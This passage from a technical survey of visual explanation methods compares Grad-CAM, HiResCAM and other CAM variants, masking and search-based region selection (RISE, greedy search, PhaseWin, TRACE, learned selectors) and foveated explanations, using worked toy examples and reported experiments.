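| Average of all four cells | 1.25 | (0.25, 0.25), (0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0), (0, 0.75) | (0.5, 0), (0, 0.75) |
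| Top-left cell only | 2 | (1, 0), (0, 0) | (0.5, 0), (0, 0.75) | (2, 0), (0, 0) |
| Top-left minus bottom-right | −1 | (1, 0), (0, −1) | (0, 0), (0, 0) | (2, 0), (0, −3) |

In the third case the positive and negative gradients cancel, so Grad-CAM gives a blank map for a network that uses two cells.

The four-region classifier, S = min(1, A + B) + 0.5C, shows how much the result depends on what the feature maps contain. Suppose first that a single feature map contains the four visibilities, with A and B in the top row and C and D below. When all four regions are fully visible, the gradients are (0, 0), (0.5, 0), which average 0.125. Grad-CAM gives 0.125 to every region, including D, which doesn't affect the score. A and B get credit only because averaging spreads C's gradient over the whole grid. HiResCAM gives 0.5 to C and nothing to the others, just as gradient times input did.

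Suppose instead that earlier layers have applied the cap. One feature map holds min(1, A + B), split into 0.5 at A and 0.5 at B, and a second holds C. The network adds the total of the first to half the total of the second. Both methods now give (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0), the same as Integrated Gradients. Both versions of the classifier compute the same score from the same image, so a Grad-CAM map depends on how a network arranges its calculation as well as on what it calculates.

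Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM highlights every location that raises the class score, and only those, if the network ends in one fully connected layer and HiResCAM uses the last convolutional layer. The score in such a network is a weighted sum of all the feature-map cells plus a bias, so the gradient for each cell is just that cell's weight. Multiplying each cell by its gradient gives that cell's term in the sum, and the unclipped map adds up to the score minus the bias. Average pooling followed by one linear layer is a special case, in which all the cells of a feature map share a weight. With two or more fully connected layers, or at an earlier convolutional layer, the gradient is only a local slope and there is no guarantee. Draelos and Carin know of no gradient method with such a guarantee for every convolutional network.

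They then compared the two methods on 1,449 photographs, using a ResNet and a DenseNet that they had altered to end in one fully connected layer without average pooling. HiResCAM's average distance from "the locations the model used" was zero, while Grad-CAM's ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the class and network. The zero is expected, because they defined those locations by the terms of the score, which HiResCAM displays. Grad-CAM's distances are more informative, because they show that its averaging changed the map for every class.

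They also showed 250 pairs of maps to online workers without naming the methods. For most classes, the workers judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For sofas, the workers found Grad-CAM more focused 80% of the time and HiResCAM 13% of the time. The Grad-CAM maps looked better even though they departed from the network's calculation. For two lung abnormalities in chest CT scans, this departure led Grad-CAM to highlight the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

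### Other ways to weight the feature maps

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on methods descended from CAM. Most of these methods keep the weighted sum of feature maps but calculate the weights differently.

Grad-CAM++ is meant for pictures with several objects of the same class. It replaces the plain average in step 3 with a weighted average that ignores negative gradients and uses second and third derivatives to set each cell's weight. Integrated Grad-CAM deals with saturation the same way Integrated Gradients does, so it needs many backward passes.

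Score-CAM uses no gradients. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, scales it to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the image by it, so that only the areas where the feature map responded stay visible. The class score for this masked image determines the feature map's weight. Ablation-CAM instead sets one feature map at a time to zero and uses the relative drop in the class score as the weight. Score-CAM's weights are therefore closer to measuring whether a feature map is sufficient for the score, and Ablation-CAM's to measuring whether it is necessary, though both apply to whole feature maps rather than to regions. Both methods must run at least part of the network once for each feature map, and a layer may have hundreds or thousands of them. ReciproCAM, which masks positions in the feature maps instead, ran 148 times faster than Score-CAM in one comparison.

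None of these weights can fix the two-by-two example, because it has only one feature map. Any method that gives that map a single positive weight returns a multiple of (2, 0), (0, 3), with the peak in the wrong cell. In Ablation-CAM, for example, removing the feature map lowers the score from 2 to 0, so the map gets a weight of 1 and is returned unchanged. LayerCAM avoids the error because it multiplies each cell by its own gradient if that gradient is positive. It was designed mainly to produce usable maps from earlier layers, which have finer grids.

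Finer-CAM changes the target instead of the weights. Two similar species of bird share most of their features, so a map for one of them may highlight the whole bird. Finer-CAM explains the difference between the two class scores, which brings out the features that distinguish the species. The user has to choose the second class, and the method works best when that class is a close competitor.

Eshghi and colleagues conclude that no weighting rule yet produces faithful, finely detailed maps with little computation and also works with every network. They still consider Grad-CAM and its close relatives the most convenient tools for a first look. In one comparison on VGG-16, newer methods did not consistently score better on two tests of faithfulness. The tests also vary so much between papers that many published scores cannot be compared.

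### A network with a blind zone

A direct way to test whether a map highlights parts of an image that the network doesn't use is to build a network that cannot use part of the image, then check whether the map highlights that part. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) does this first in theory and then with a trained network.

Their theorem concerns a small network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU, max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small block of cells) and one linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the grid to zero, so the score cannot depend on that half. All the other weights are random, as they are before training. If the layer has V filters, and V is more than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at any cell satisfies

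E[L_ij] ≥ ((V − 20)/√V) × √(h′w′/(16π)) × (τ²/(hw)) × ‖m‖.

Here h × w is the size of the feature maps before pooling, h′ × w′ is their size afterwards, and τ is the standard deviation of the random weights. ‖m‖, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, measures the brightness of the image patch that the cell responds to. The right-hand side is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, and it does not depend on whether the cell lies in the upper or lower half. On average, Grad-CAM therefore highlights every part of the image that is not completely black, even parts the network cannot use.

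The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because the positive average comes from clipping. In a random network, a weight α_k is as likely to be negative as positive, so the unclipped total at each cell averages zero over many networks. Setting the negative totals to zero raises the average above zero. The theorem is also about random networks, which make no useful decisions, though Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite research in which some networks stay close to their random starting weights during training.

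The experiment with a trained network is more persuasive. Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG-16 so that its final feature maps had 14 × 14 cells, and permanently set the weights from the bottom nine rows to the first fully connected layer to zero. Cells in the top five rows respond to large patches that extend well down the image, so the network could still use much of the lower half. Only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, had no influence on the output. After training on ImageNet, the network's top answer was right for 66.5% of images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without this blind zone.

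They then made two sets of 100 pictures, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blind zone. For STACK-MIX, they joined the upper part of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom strip of another from the same class. The joins are obvious, so for STACK-GEN they used an image generator to produce more natural scenes of one animal stacked on another. They cropped these scenes to put the lower animal mostly in the blind zone.

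For each map, they divided the size of the part in the blind zone by the size of the whole, measuring size as the square root of the sum of the squared values. Because of the square root, a map with the same value everywhere would score about 49%, not 24%. The averages were:

| Method | What sets the weights | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7% | 21.6% |
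| Grad-CAM++ | Positive gradients and higher derivatives | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| XGrad-CAM | Gradients, counted more where the feature map is strong | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Score-CAM | Score of the image masked by the feature map | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | Drop in the score without the feature map | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Opti-CAM | Search for the weights whose combined mask gives the highest score | 32.7% | 32.0% |
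| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern in the feature maps, whatever the class | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient for each cell | 0% | 0% |

All the methods except HiResCAM give each feature map one weight for the whole grid, and all of these highlighted the blind zone. If a filter responds to fur and the fur of the upper animal raises the score, the fur of the lower animal becomes bright too. Grad-CAM's result varied a lot between pictures, with a standard deviation of 13.4 points on STACK-MIX. Eigen-CAM did no better than a uniform map. Among the methods with more elaborate weights, Grad-CAM++ and Opti-CAM did worse than Grad-CAM, and Score-CAM did only slightly better.

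These pictures make the error likely because they put a second animal of the right class where the network cannot use it. Few real networks have a sharp blind zone, and a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer cannot have a blind zone of this kind, because it weights all the cells of a feature map equally. But a network with several fully connected layers can weight different places very differently, and users cannot tell this from the Grad-CAM map. The usual check with random weights does not catch this fault either, because Grad-CAM passes it.

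HiResCAM's result is perfect, but it makes the opposite error by leaving blank part of the image that affects the score. The gradient is zero in all nine disconnected rows, so HiResCAM's map is blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% has no influence. The strip in between affects the score through the large patches that the upper cells respond to. HiResCAM was right about which cells the network used, but enlarging the grid to the size of the image hid how much of the image those cells respond to. Draelos and Carin's guarantee does not cover this network, because it has three fully connected layers. The zeros in the table follow from the missing connections.

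### Patch tokens in vision transformers

A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps, so Grad-CAM needs a substitute. One possible substitute is a set of grids built from the patch tokens, which are the lists of numbers that represent the patches. The first number from each token goes into one grid, at the position of its patch in the image. The second numbers form another grid, and so on. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives grids of 14 × 14 cells. Steps 3 to 5 then work as before.

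However, the grid may not mean the same thing as it does in a convolutional network. The patches exchange information in every layer, so a late token may not mainly represent its own patch. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025), which applied Grad-CAM to a late layer in this way, suggests that enlarging such a grid does not adequately show how important each pixel is.

Using the last layer, as is usually advised for convolutional networks, does not work for a standard vision transformer. The transformer computes the class scores only from the class token, an extra token that belongs to no patch. Changing a patch token after the last layer therefore has no effect on any score, so its gradient is zero and a map made from these gradients is blank.

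*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six places within each layer to take the grids from, including the tokens before and after various steps and the weights with which tokens mix. One can also either average the gradients over the patch tokens or use those of the class token. With the 12 layers of ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, these options alone give 144 possible maps. Wall and colleagues computed such maps for one photograph of a terrier, which the network classified correctly. Some were bright on the dog, others on its surroundings, and some looked almost like negatives of the expected map. Middle layers often gave more plausible maps than the last layer, but a plausible-looking map is a poor reason to choose a layer.

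Some transformers have this problem less than others. The Swin transformer mixes information within small windows and merges neighbouring patches in stages, so its last layer still produces a spatial grid. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, used Swin to argue that Grad-CAM needs a network that keeps such a grid up to its output, whether or not the network uses convolution. The grid can be very coarse, though, with only 2 × 2 cells for their 64-pixel images of semiconductor wafers. Their measurements only partly support the argument, because the ranking of the networks reversed when they filled removed areas with blur instead of zeros.

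Researchers seldom report which version of Grad-CAM they used on a transformer. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers from major computer vision and machine learning venues and one open-access journal. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, 17 cited only a software library, and 13 cited nothing. Only 26 justified their adaptation or explicitly relied on earlier work that had done so. To reproduce one of these maps, a reader needs to know which layer it came from, where in that layer, which target score's gradients set the weights, and how the tokens were arranged into a grid.

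## Selecting regions by hiding and revealing them

Selection-based explanations avoid Grad-CAM's choice of layer, because most of them need only the network's inputs and outputs. The usual procedure is:

1. Divide the image into regions, such as squares or superpixels (groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours).
2. Make masked versions of the image, each of which keeps some regions and puts a replacement value, such as black, in the others.
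3. Run the network on each masked version and record its output for the class in question.
4. Return the set of regions that does best by a chosen criterion.

The criterion can be sufficiency, necessity or a mix of the two. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, define all three for an output f between 0 and 1, such as a class probability. If U is the set of all regions and f(S) is the output when only the regions in S are visible, then

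sufficiency(S) = f(S),

necessity(S) = 1 − f(U without S),

mix(S) = α × sufficiency(S) + (1 − α) × necessity(S).

These are matters of degree, whereas the definitions of Bharti and colleagues give a yes or a no.

The full score of the four-region classifier, S = min(1, A + B) + 0.5C, is 1.5 rather than 1, so its necessity is the drop from 1.5. If removing a region sets its visibility to zero, the results are:

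| Regions | Score with only these visible | Drop when these are hidden | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (or B) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A and C (or B and C) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| A, B and C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Suppose the explanation may contain only two regions. Sufficiency favours either A and C or B and C, while necessity favours A and B. The equal mix ranks all three pairs the same.

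Each choice of which regions to hide gives a different masked image. With four regions there are only 16 such images, so one can try them all. With fifty there are more than 10¹⁵, which is too many to try, and the methods below differ mainly in which ones they use.

### Hiding one region at a time

The simplest method is occlusion. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. They wanted to know whether the network had located the object or was relying only on the surroundings.

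An occlusion map records how the class score changes at each position of the square. The score sometimes rises, which may mean that the square has covered an object of a competing class. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found that 35 pixels was a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one.

The size of the square can also determine whether occlusion finds a region. In the four-region example, hiding A, B or D alone leaves the score at 1.5, while hiding C lowers it to 1.0. Occlusion therefore finds only C, as the plain gradient did, even though occlusion makes a large change to the image rather than a tiny one. If A and B were next to each other, a square large enough to cover both would lower the score to 0.5, but if they were in opposite corners, no square of reasonable size would cover both and reveal that the classifier uses them.

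### Random masks

One way to detect redundant regions is to hide many regions at once. RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced, does this at random. It scores a pixel by the network's average output over the masked images in which that pixel is visible. With N masks M₁, …, M_N, each of which keeps a share p of the image on average, the importance of pixel i is approximately

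(1/(N × p)) × [f(x·M₁) × M₁(i) + … + f(x·M_N) × M_N(i)].

RISE makes each mask by randomly showing or hiding each cell of a 7 × 7 grid with equal probability, enlarging the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, and cropping it at a random offset. Choosing separately for every pixel would give an enormous number of possible masks, and the speckled images might affect the network in odd ways. The enlarged masks have soft edges where pixels are only partly visible, so a pixel's importance is not exactly an average over the masks that show it. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that this interpretation is exact only if one ignores the enlargement. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. Some maps were still noisy, especially for images with objects of different sizes.

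In one example from Petsiuk and colleagues, ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep, and they suggest that the training data had few black sheep. They also applied RISE to a network that writes captions, using the probability of the next word as the output, and got separate maps for "horse" and "carriage".

For the four-region classifier, one can calculate the exact averages that RISE would estimate with a separate coin flip for each region. They depend on how much of the image the masks show:

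| Chance that a region is visible | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.46 | 1.36 |

The numbers are average scores, so D is positive in every row and only the differences between regions are informative. When the masks hide most of the image, A and B rank above C, because when either is visible, the other is usually hidden and can't supply the first point. When the masks show most of the image, C ranks highest, because when either A or B is hidden, the other is usually visible and supplies that point. RISE therefore comes closer to measuring sufficiency when the masks hide most of the image, and closer to measuring necessity when they show most of it. Petsiuk and colleagues used 50%, where A, B and C tie, but nothing about the classifier makes that the right setting.

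The replacement value can also create false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if the visible part of an image is oval and the rest is a constant colour, the network may classify the image as a balloon. Blurring the hidden parts makes this less likely.

### Soft masks

Random masks waste many runs on uninformative combinations. If gradients are available, one can instead start with any mask and improve it step by step. A soft mask makes this possible by giving each pixel a visibility between 0 and 1 instead of keeping or removing it. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), an early example by Fong and Vedaldi, uses backpropagation to find the mask with the largest effect on the output.

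Because this search follows gradients, saturation can make it stop before it finds the best mask. Suppose the search minimises the four-region classifier's score plus a penalty of 0.1 for each hidden region. The best mask hides A, B and C, for a total of 0.3. But a search that starts from the full image will hide only C and stop at 1.1, because slightly fading A or B increases the penalty without lowering the score. A different starting mask could avoid this.

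Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, look for the opposite kind of mask, one that shows as little as possible while preserving the output. Their method, SEAMS, starts with an unrestricted number ℓ for each pixel and turns it into a visibility M:

u = ln(1 + exp(ℓ)),

M = min(1, α × u / mean(u)).

The budget α limits the average visibility, so raising one pixel's share lowers the others'. This competition pushes most pixels close to 0 or 1 without any explicit rounding. The search then adjusts the pixel numbers and the budget together, over 2,000 steps per image, to minimise

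(average squared difference between the original output and the output for the masked image) + 2α.

SEAMS fills the hidden areas with a mixture of a heavily blurred copy of the image and a strongly warped and recoloured copy. The warped copy is meant to stop the network from relying on colours and textures that survive blurring. SEAMS also slightly shifts, rotates and recolours the masked image at each step, so that the mask cannot depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.

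A mask can be chosen to preserve a class probability, the network's summary of the whole image, or the tokens of its individual patches. These three targets gave different masks for the same photograph. Trędowicz and colleagues also found that the pixels sufficient for a vision transformer often differed from those sufficient for ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, even when the masks preserved the two networks' outputs about equally well. They conclude that which pixels are sufficient depends on the architecture. That is plausible, but redundancy could also produce such differences, since one image may have several sufficient masks for the same network.

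The four-region classifier has infinitely many smallest masks. To keep the score at 1.5 with as little total visibility as possible, C must be fully visible, and the visibilities of A and B must add up to 1. For example, a mask can show all of A, all of B, or half of each. SEAMS produces similar masks from different random starts, but this does not prove that no other mask would work as well, because the search may keep arriving at the same solution.

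### Greedy search

Greedy search builds a set one region at a time. It tries adding each remaining region to the current set, keeps the one that raises the criterion most, and repeats. With 50 regions, a complete ranking takes 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 trials, compared with more than 10¹⁵ for trying every possible set.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, apply this to images. They cut the image into a grid of patches and rank the patches with an existing saliency map. They then put the top few patches in one region, the next few in another, and so on, so a region may consist of patches from different parts of the image. The search maximises the sum of four scores:

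- Confidence is high when the network is not very uncertain about the visible regions.
- Effectiveness is high when the selected regions have different features from one another.
- Consistency is high when the features of the visible regions resemble those of the target, such as the whole image.
- Collaboration is high when hiding the selected regions makes the features of the remaining image unlike the target.

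Consistency is a form of sufficiency, and collaboration is a form of necessity, though both compare internal features rather than class scores.

Chen and colleagues also use the search to investigate mistakes. When a network misidentifies a bird, they look for the regions that best support the true species and treat the remaining regions as the cause of the mistake. This is a reasonable starting point, but some of those remaining regions may have had no effect.

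Greedy search has a well-known guarantee if adding a region never lowers the criterion and if gains diminish, which means that a region adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller set within it. Functions with diminishing gains are called submodular. Suppose the best set of k regions is worth V and the empty set is worth zero. At any step, adding all k of those regions would bring the current set up to at least V. Because gains diminish, their separate gains add up to at least the remaining gap, so at least one of them would close 1/k of it. Greedy search picks the best region available, so it closes at least that much. After k steps the gap is at most

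(1 − 1/k)ᵏ × V,

which is always less than V/e, or about 37% of V. The greedy set is therefore worth at least 63% of the best one.

For sufficiency, the four-region classifier meets both conditions. Greedy search first picks A or B, which gives a score of 1.0, and then C, which raises it to 1.5, the highest score any set can reach. But {A, C} and {B, C} score equally well, and only the tie-breaking rule decides which one the user sees. If the search picks A first, B adds nothing and ties with D, which the classifier ignores. A user who saw only this ranking would wrongly conclude that B doesn't matter. It would be more accurate to report both sets, or to report that C is in both and that A and B are interchangeable.

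The gain from revealing a region can also grow as others are revealed. Suppose a classifier gives 1 point for a bicycle if a wheel and a frame are both visible, and 0.1 for grass. A greedy search that uses only sufficiency picks the grass first, because a wheel or a frame alone scores nothing. If it can pick only two regions, it ends with 0.1 points, whereas the wheel and frame together would score 1. Adding necessity to the criterion solves this case, because hiding the wheel or the frame lowers the score by 1 point, so the search picks one of them first.

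However, the mix that solves this problem generally loses the guarantee. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *PhaseWin* that an equal mix of sufficiency and necessity cannot have diminishing gains, except in the special case where each region always adds the same amount. When a region joins an empty set, sufficiency contributes the score the region produces alone, and necessity contributes the drop from hiding it in the full image. When the region joins last, the two contributions are swapped, so the total gain is the same. If gains can never grow between the first and last positions, they therefore cannot shrink either. The four-region classifier is an example of the special case, since A, B and C each add 0.5 to the equal mix whenever they join.

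Chen and colleagues prove that their four-part score has diminishing gains, but the proof relies heavily on the assumption that each added region "is contributing to model interpretation". Yet the effectiveness score can fall when a new region closely resembles one already in the set. Real networks can also break the other condition. In one case, restoring a few pixels to a sufficient part of a ladybug changed the classification to a newt. The 63% guarantee doesn't explain why greedy search often works well in practice.

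### PhaseWin

Greedy search tries every remaining region again after each choice, even those that looked hopeless the last time. PhaseWin saves most of this work by searching in phases:

1. Try every remaining region and accept the one with the largest gain, called the anchor.
2. Compare the other gains with the anchor's. Put regions with large gains in a pool, defer those with moderate gains to the next phase, and discard those with tiny gains.
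3. Sort the pool by gain and place the best few regions in a window, 16 of them when the image has 50 regions.
4. Measure the gains of some regions in the window again, because the set has changed, and accept or postpone each one. End the phase when a new gain is too small compared with the most recent reference gain.

In the four-region example with sufficiency as the criterion, the gains are 1 for A and B, 0.5 for C and 0 for D. If A becomes the anchor, B enters the pool because its gain was just as large. B's gain is now 0, so the phase ends, and the next phase picks C.

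Gu and colleagues give a guarantee for PhaseWin that assumes regions form blocks. The first region chosen from a block brings a large gain, and later ones add little, as with A and B. If there are only a few blocks, PhaseWin needs only a few phases, and the number of trials grows in proportion to the number of regions rather than its square. Under further assumptions, the quality of the result approaches the same 63%.

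But these assumptions conflict with the equal mix, because a region's first and last gains are equal under that criterion. A region with a large gain at the start must have an equally large gain at the end, when its block is already represented. The block assumption can therefore hold for the equal mix only if every block contains a single region, and then the number of blocks is no longer small. The assumption could still hold for sufficiency alone. PhaseWin's experiments use the equal mix, so the support for the method there is empirical. Its rankings are nearly as good as those of greedy search and take roughly half as many runs of the network.

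### Searching for a set of fixed size

Greedy search and PhaseWin produce rankings, but many users only want a small set of regions, and the best set may not be at the top of a greedy ranking. Suppose region P scores 0.6 alone, while Q and R score 0.5 each. P shares content with both Q and R, so pairing it with either one scores 0.8, but Q and R together score 1.0. Greedy search picks P first, so it cannot return Q and R as the best pair.

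TRACE, which Gu and colleagues introduced in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need*, searches directly for a set of exactly k regions. It gives every region a preference, initially zero, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of sets by adding random noise to the preferences and taking the k highest regions each time.
2. Score each set, usually by sufficiency alone, which takes one run of the network per set.
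3. Keep the best-scoring share of the batch and count how often each region appears in it.
4. Raise the preferences of regions that appear often and lower those of regions that appear seldom.

Finally, TRACE returns the best set it has scored. This general technique is called the cross-entropy method. Because the method scores whole sets, it can identify a wheel and a frame that score well together even if neither scores anything alone.

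With k = 2, the four-region classifier has six possible sets. {A, C} and {B, C} score 1.5, {C, D} scores 0.5, and the other three score 1.0. If TRACE samples all six and keeps the best two, C appears in both, A and B in one each, and D in neither. These frequencies suggest, fairly accurately, that C is essential and that A and B can replace each other. But TRACE returns only one of the two sets, so the user doesn't see the frequencies.

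The user has to choose k in advance, and results can vary slightly between runs. TRACE returns the best set it tried but doesn't guarantee that no better one exists. When the user wants a complete ranking, Gu and colleagues also use regions from TRACE's set to give greedy search or PhaseWin a better start. The search then ranks the remaining regions.

Gu and colleagues tested TRACE on multimodal language models, which take images and text and answer in words. For these models, the score is the probability of the first token of an answer, such as "yes". In one test, RePOPE, which uses questions about what an image contains, they took questions that the models had got wrong and looked for a single set of regions that would produce the right answer. TRACE found such a set for 255 of 270 questions with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 with LLaVA-v1.5-7B.

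These results show that hiding part of an image can often correct a model's answer, but they are weaker evidence about what caused the mistake. If a model wrongly claims to see a dog, a mask that hides most of the picture may change its answer to "no" without isolating what it had mistaken for a dog. Correcting mistakes this way also requires knowing the right answer, or at least suspecting that the original one is wrong.

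### Learned selectors

All of these searches start afresh for every image. A learned selector does the work in advance. It is a second neural network that takes in the whole image and names the important regions in a single run. A third network, the predictor, receives only those regions and has to predict the label. L2X and INVASE, two well-known methods of this kind, train the selector and predictor together to maximise the average of

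log(probability of the correct label, given the selected regions) − λ × (number of selected regions).

INVASE uses this penalty to keep its selections small, whereas L2X fixes the number of regions in advance. The labels can come from the data or from an existing network. To explain that network, they have to come from the network itself, because a selector trained on labels from the data learns which regions predict the true label.

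This training has a serious flaw, because the choice of region can itself reveal the answer. Suppose a selector always shows the top-left pixel of a cat photograph and the bottom-right pixel of a dog photograph. The colours of these pixels don't help identify the animal, but a predictor trained with this selector soon learns that a visible top-left pixel means "cat", and it is always right. The selector has classified the image itself and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel. Similarly, a selector for the four-region classifier could show D for high scores and nothing for low ones. The predictor could then tell high scores from low ones by whether D is visible, even though the classifier ignores D.

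Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that the training objective rewards this. If the image determines the label and there are at least as many pixels as classes, the best solution under a penalty on the number of pixels selects at most one pixel per image. They also built EVAL-X, a test that replaces the predictor with one trained on random selections. Each pixel has an even chance of being visible during this training, whatever the image contains, so the new predictor cannot learn a selector's code. They tried the test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where guessing is right about 10% of the time:

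| Selector | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, limited to one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Nearly all of L2X's apparent accuracy came from the code. REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' own method, trains the selector against a predictor that learns from random selections. Two radiologists also ranked its selections on chest X-rays first among four methods almost every time.

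Jethani and colleagues describe a subtler way to hide information. In some problems, one input determines which of the others matter. For a patient with chest pain, an abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, makes a heart scan informative, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can use the troponin level to choose between the two images, then leave troponin out of the explanation. The chosen image is informative, but the user doesn't learn that the choice depended on troponin.

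### Detecting answers in the selection

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers both the cat-and-dog code and the missing troponin. Let v be the selected regions, a their contents and y the label. A selection encodes information if, for some selections that actually occur,

P(y | v contains a, and the selector chose v) ≠ P(y | v contains a).

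In other words, knowing that the selector chose these regions helps predict the label, even for someone who already knows what the regions contain. A selector that always shows the same regions cannot encode anything, because its choice doesn't depend on the image.

Puli and colleagues tested this on images made of four patches. The left patches were coloured, and each right patch showed a cat or a dog. The colour determined whether the upper or the lower animal set the label. An explanation that shows only the animal that set the label is incomplete because it hides the role of the colour.

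EVAL-X scores a selection by the average log-probability of the correct label, so higher is better, and a coin flip scores −0.69. The complete explanation scored best, at −0.34. But the explanation that hid the colour scored −0.41, higher than the −0.61 for always showing the lower animal, which encodes nothing. EVAL-X can therefore identify encoding when a selector can reach the best possible score, but not reliably when the selector is limited to a few regions. REAL-X has the same weakness. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one patch, it selected the relevant animal and left out the colour on every image.

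Their own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score. The penalty measures how much the selector's choice of regions reveals about the label beyond what their contents reveal. With this penalty, the explanation that hid the colour dropped to −0.87, below the −0.61 for always showing the lower animal. They prove that a large enough penalty makes any selection that encodes score below any that doesn't. But the test must estimate the penalty with additional trained models, and errors in those models can give a low score to a selection that doesn't encode. It is also debatable whether always seeing the lower animal, which is irrelevant about half the time, helps a user more than seeing the animal that determined the label.

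Encoding can happen without a trained selector. One rule that Puli and colleagues tested finds the most likely label from the whole input, then shows the single part that best supports that label by itself, which is essentially a search for the most sufficient region. In their example, a review reads "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great". The rule selects "terrible" because that word best supports a negative verdict, although it describes the day and not the film. The same can happen with images when a search uses sufficiency alone. The region that scores highest for "dog" in isolation might be a toy on the carpet, even if the network used the real dog beside it when given the whole image.

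## Keeping the rest of the image blurred, as in peripheral vision

Foveated explanations show a few places in an image sharply and blur the rest. The blurred areas lose fine detail but keep the scene's layout, main colours and largest shapes. Blurring these areas is less likely to create false evidence than replacing them with a plain colour. The explanation consists of the places where restoring the detail helps the network most.

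### How FovEx places its fixations

Panda, Tiezzi and colleagues (2025), in *FovEx*, apply this idea to any classifier that supplies gradients, whether it is a convolutional network or a vision transformer. They take the foveation from NeVA, a model of human eye movements that Schwinn, Precup and colleagues (2022) describe in *Behind the Machine's Gaze*. Given an image x and a class, FovEx works as follows:

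1. Make a blurred copy of the image, x̄ = x ∗ G(σ_b). Each pixel of the copy is a weighted average of the pixels around it, and σ_b sets how far the averaging reaches.
2. Pick a starting fixation f and centre a round window on it. The window's weight W is 1 at the fixation and falls towards 0 along a bell curve (a Gaussian) of width σ_f.
3. Mix the two versions pixel by pixel: W · x + (1 − W) · x̄. The result is sharp at the fixation and blurred far away from it.
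4. From the second fixation onwards, keep part of the earlier windows. The accumulated window is G_t = W_t + βW_(t−1) + β²W_(t−2) + …, and the network receives the view s_t = G_t · x + (1 − G_t) · x̄. The forgetting factor β lies between 0 and 1. Despite its name, a higher value means that more of the earlier fixations stays sharp.
5. Compute the loss L, which is low when the network's output for this view matches the chosen class. Then move the fixation in the direction that lowers the loss, f_new = f − λ × ∂L/∂f, and repeat for a fixed number of steps.
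6. If those steps bring no improvement, start again from a random place.
7. After N fixations, put a Gaussian of width σ_f at each one, add them up, and rescale the total to run from 0 to 1. This is the map: E = rescale(ε_1 + … + ε_N).

Step 5 depends on the window being smooth. A small shift of the fixation then changes the view slightly, so backpropagation can compute how the loss would respond. But the gradient mostly reflects the area around the window's edge. The window's slope is greatest one width from the fixation and about 450 times smaller at four widths. A fixation that starts in an empty corner may therefore never reach an object on the other side of the image, which is why the method needs restarts.

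Panda and colleagues tested most of the settings on ViT-B/16:

| Setting | Default | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Window width σ_f | 0.15 | The map marks larger areas and fits the object less tightly |
| Blur σ_b | 10 | Less detail survives outside the window |
| Forgetting factor β | 0.1 | Earlier fixations stay sharper, but the maps look worse |
| Number of fixations N | 10 | Most scores improve, but the map takes longer |
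| Steps per fixation | 20 | Most scores improve, but the map takes longer |
| Random restarts | On | With restarts off, the fixations lie closer together |

The default β of 0.1 strongly affects which places FovEx finds. The previous fixation keeps only a tenth of its sharpness, and the one before that a hundredth. FovEx therefore comes close to running ten separate searches for the single most helpful place, and hardly searches for places that help in combination. If a network needs both a wheel and a frame to recognise a bicycle, the search may gain little from fixating on either.

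The final map also gives every fixation equal weight, because Panda and colleagues found that other weightings did not improve the explanations. Its brightness therefore shows where fixations are dense, and a fixation that barely lowered the loss adds as much brightness as one that determined the classification.

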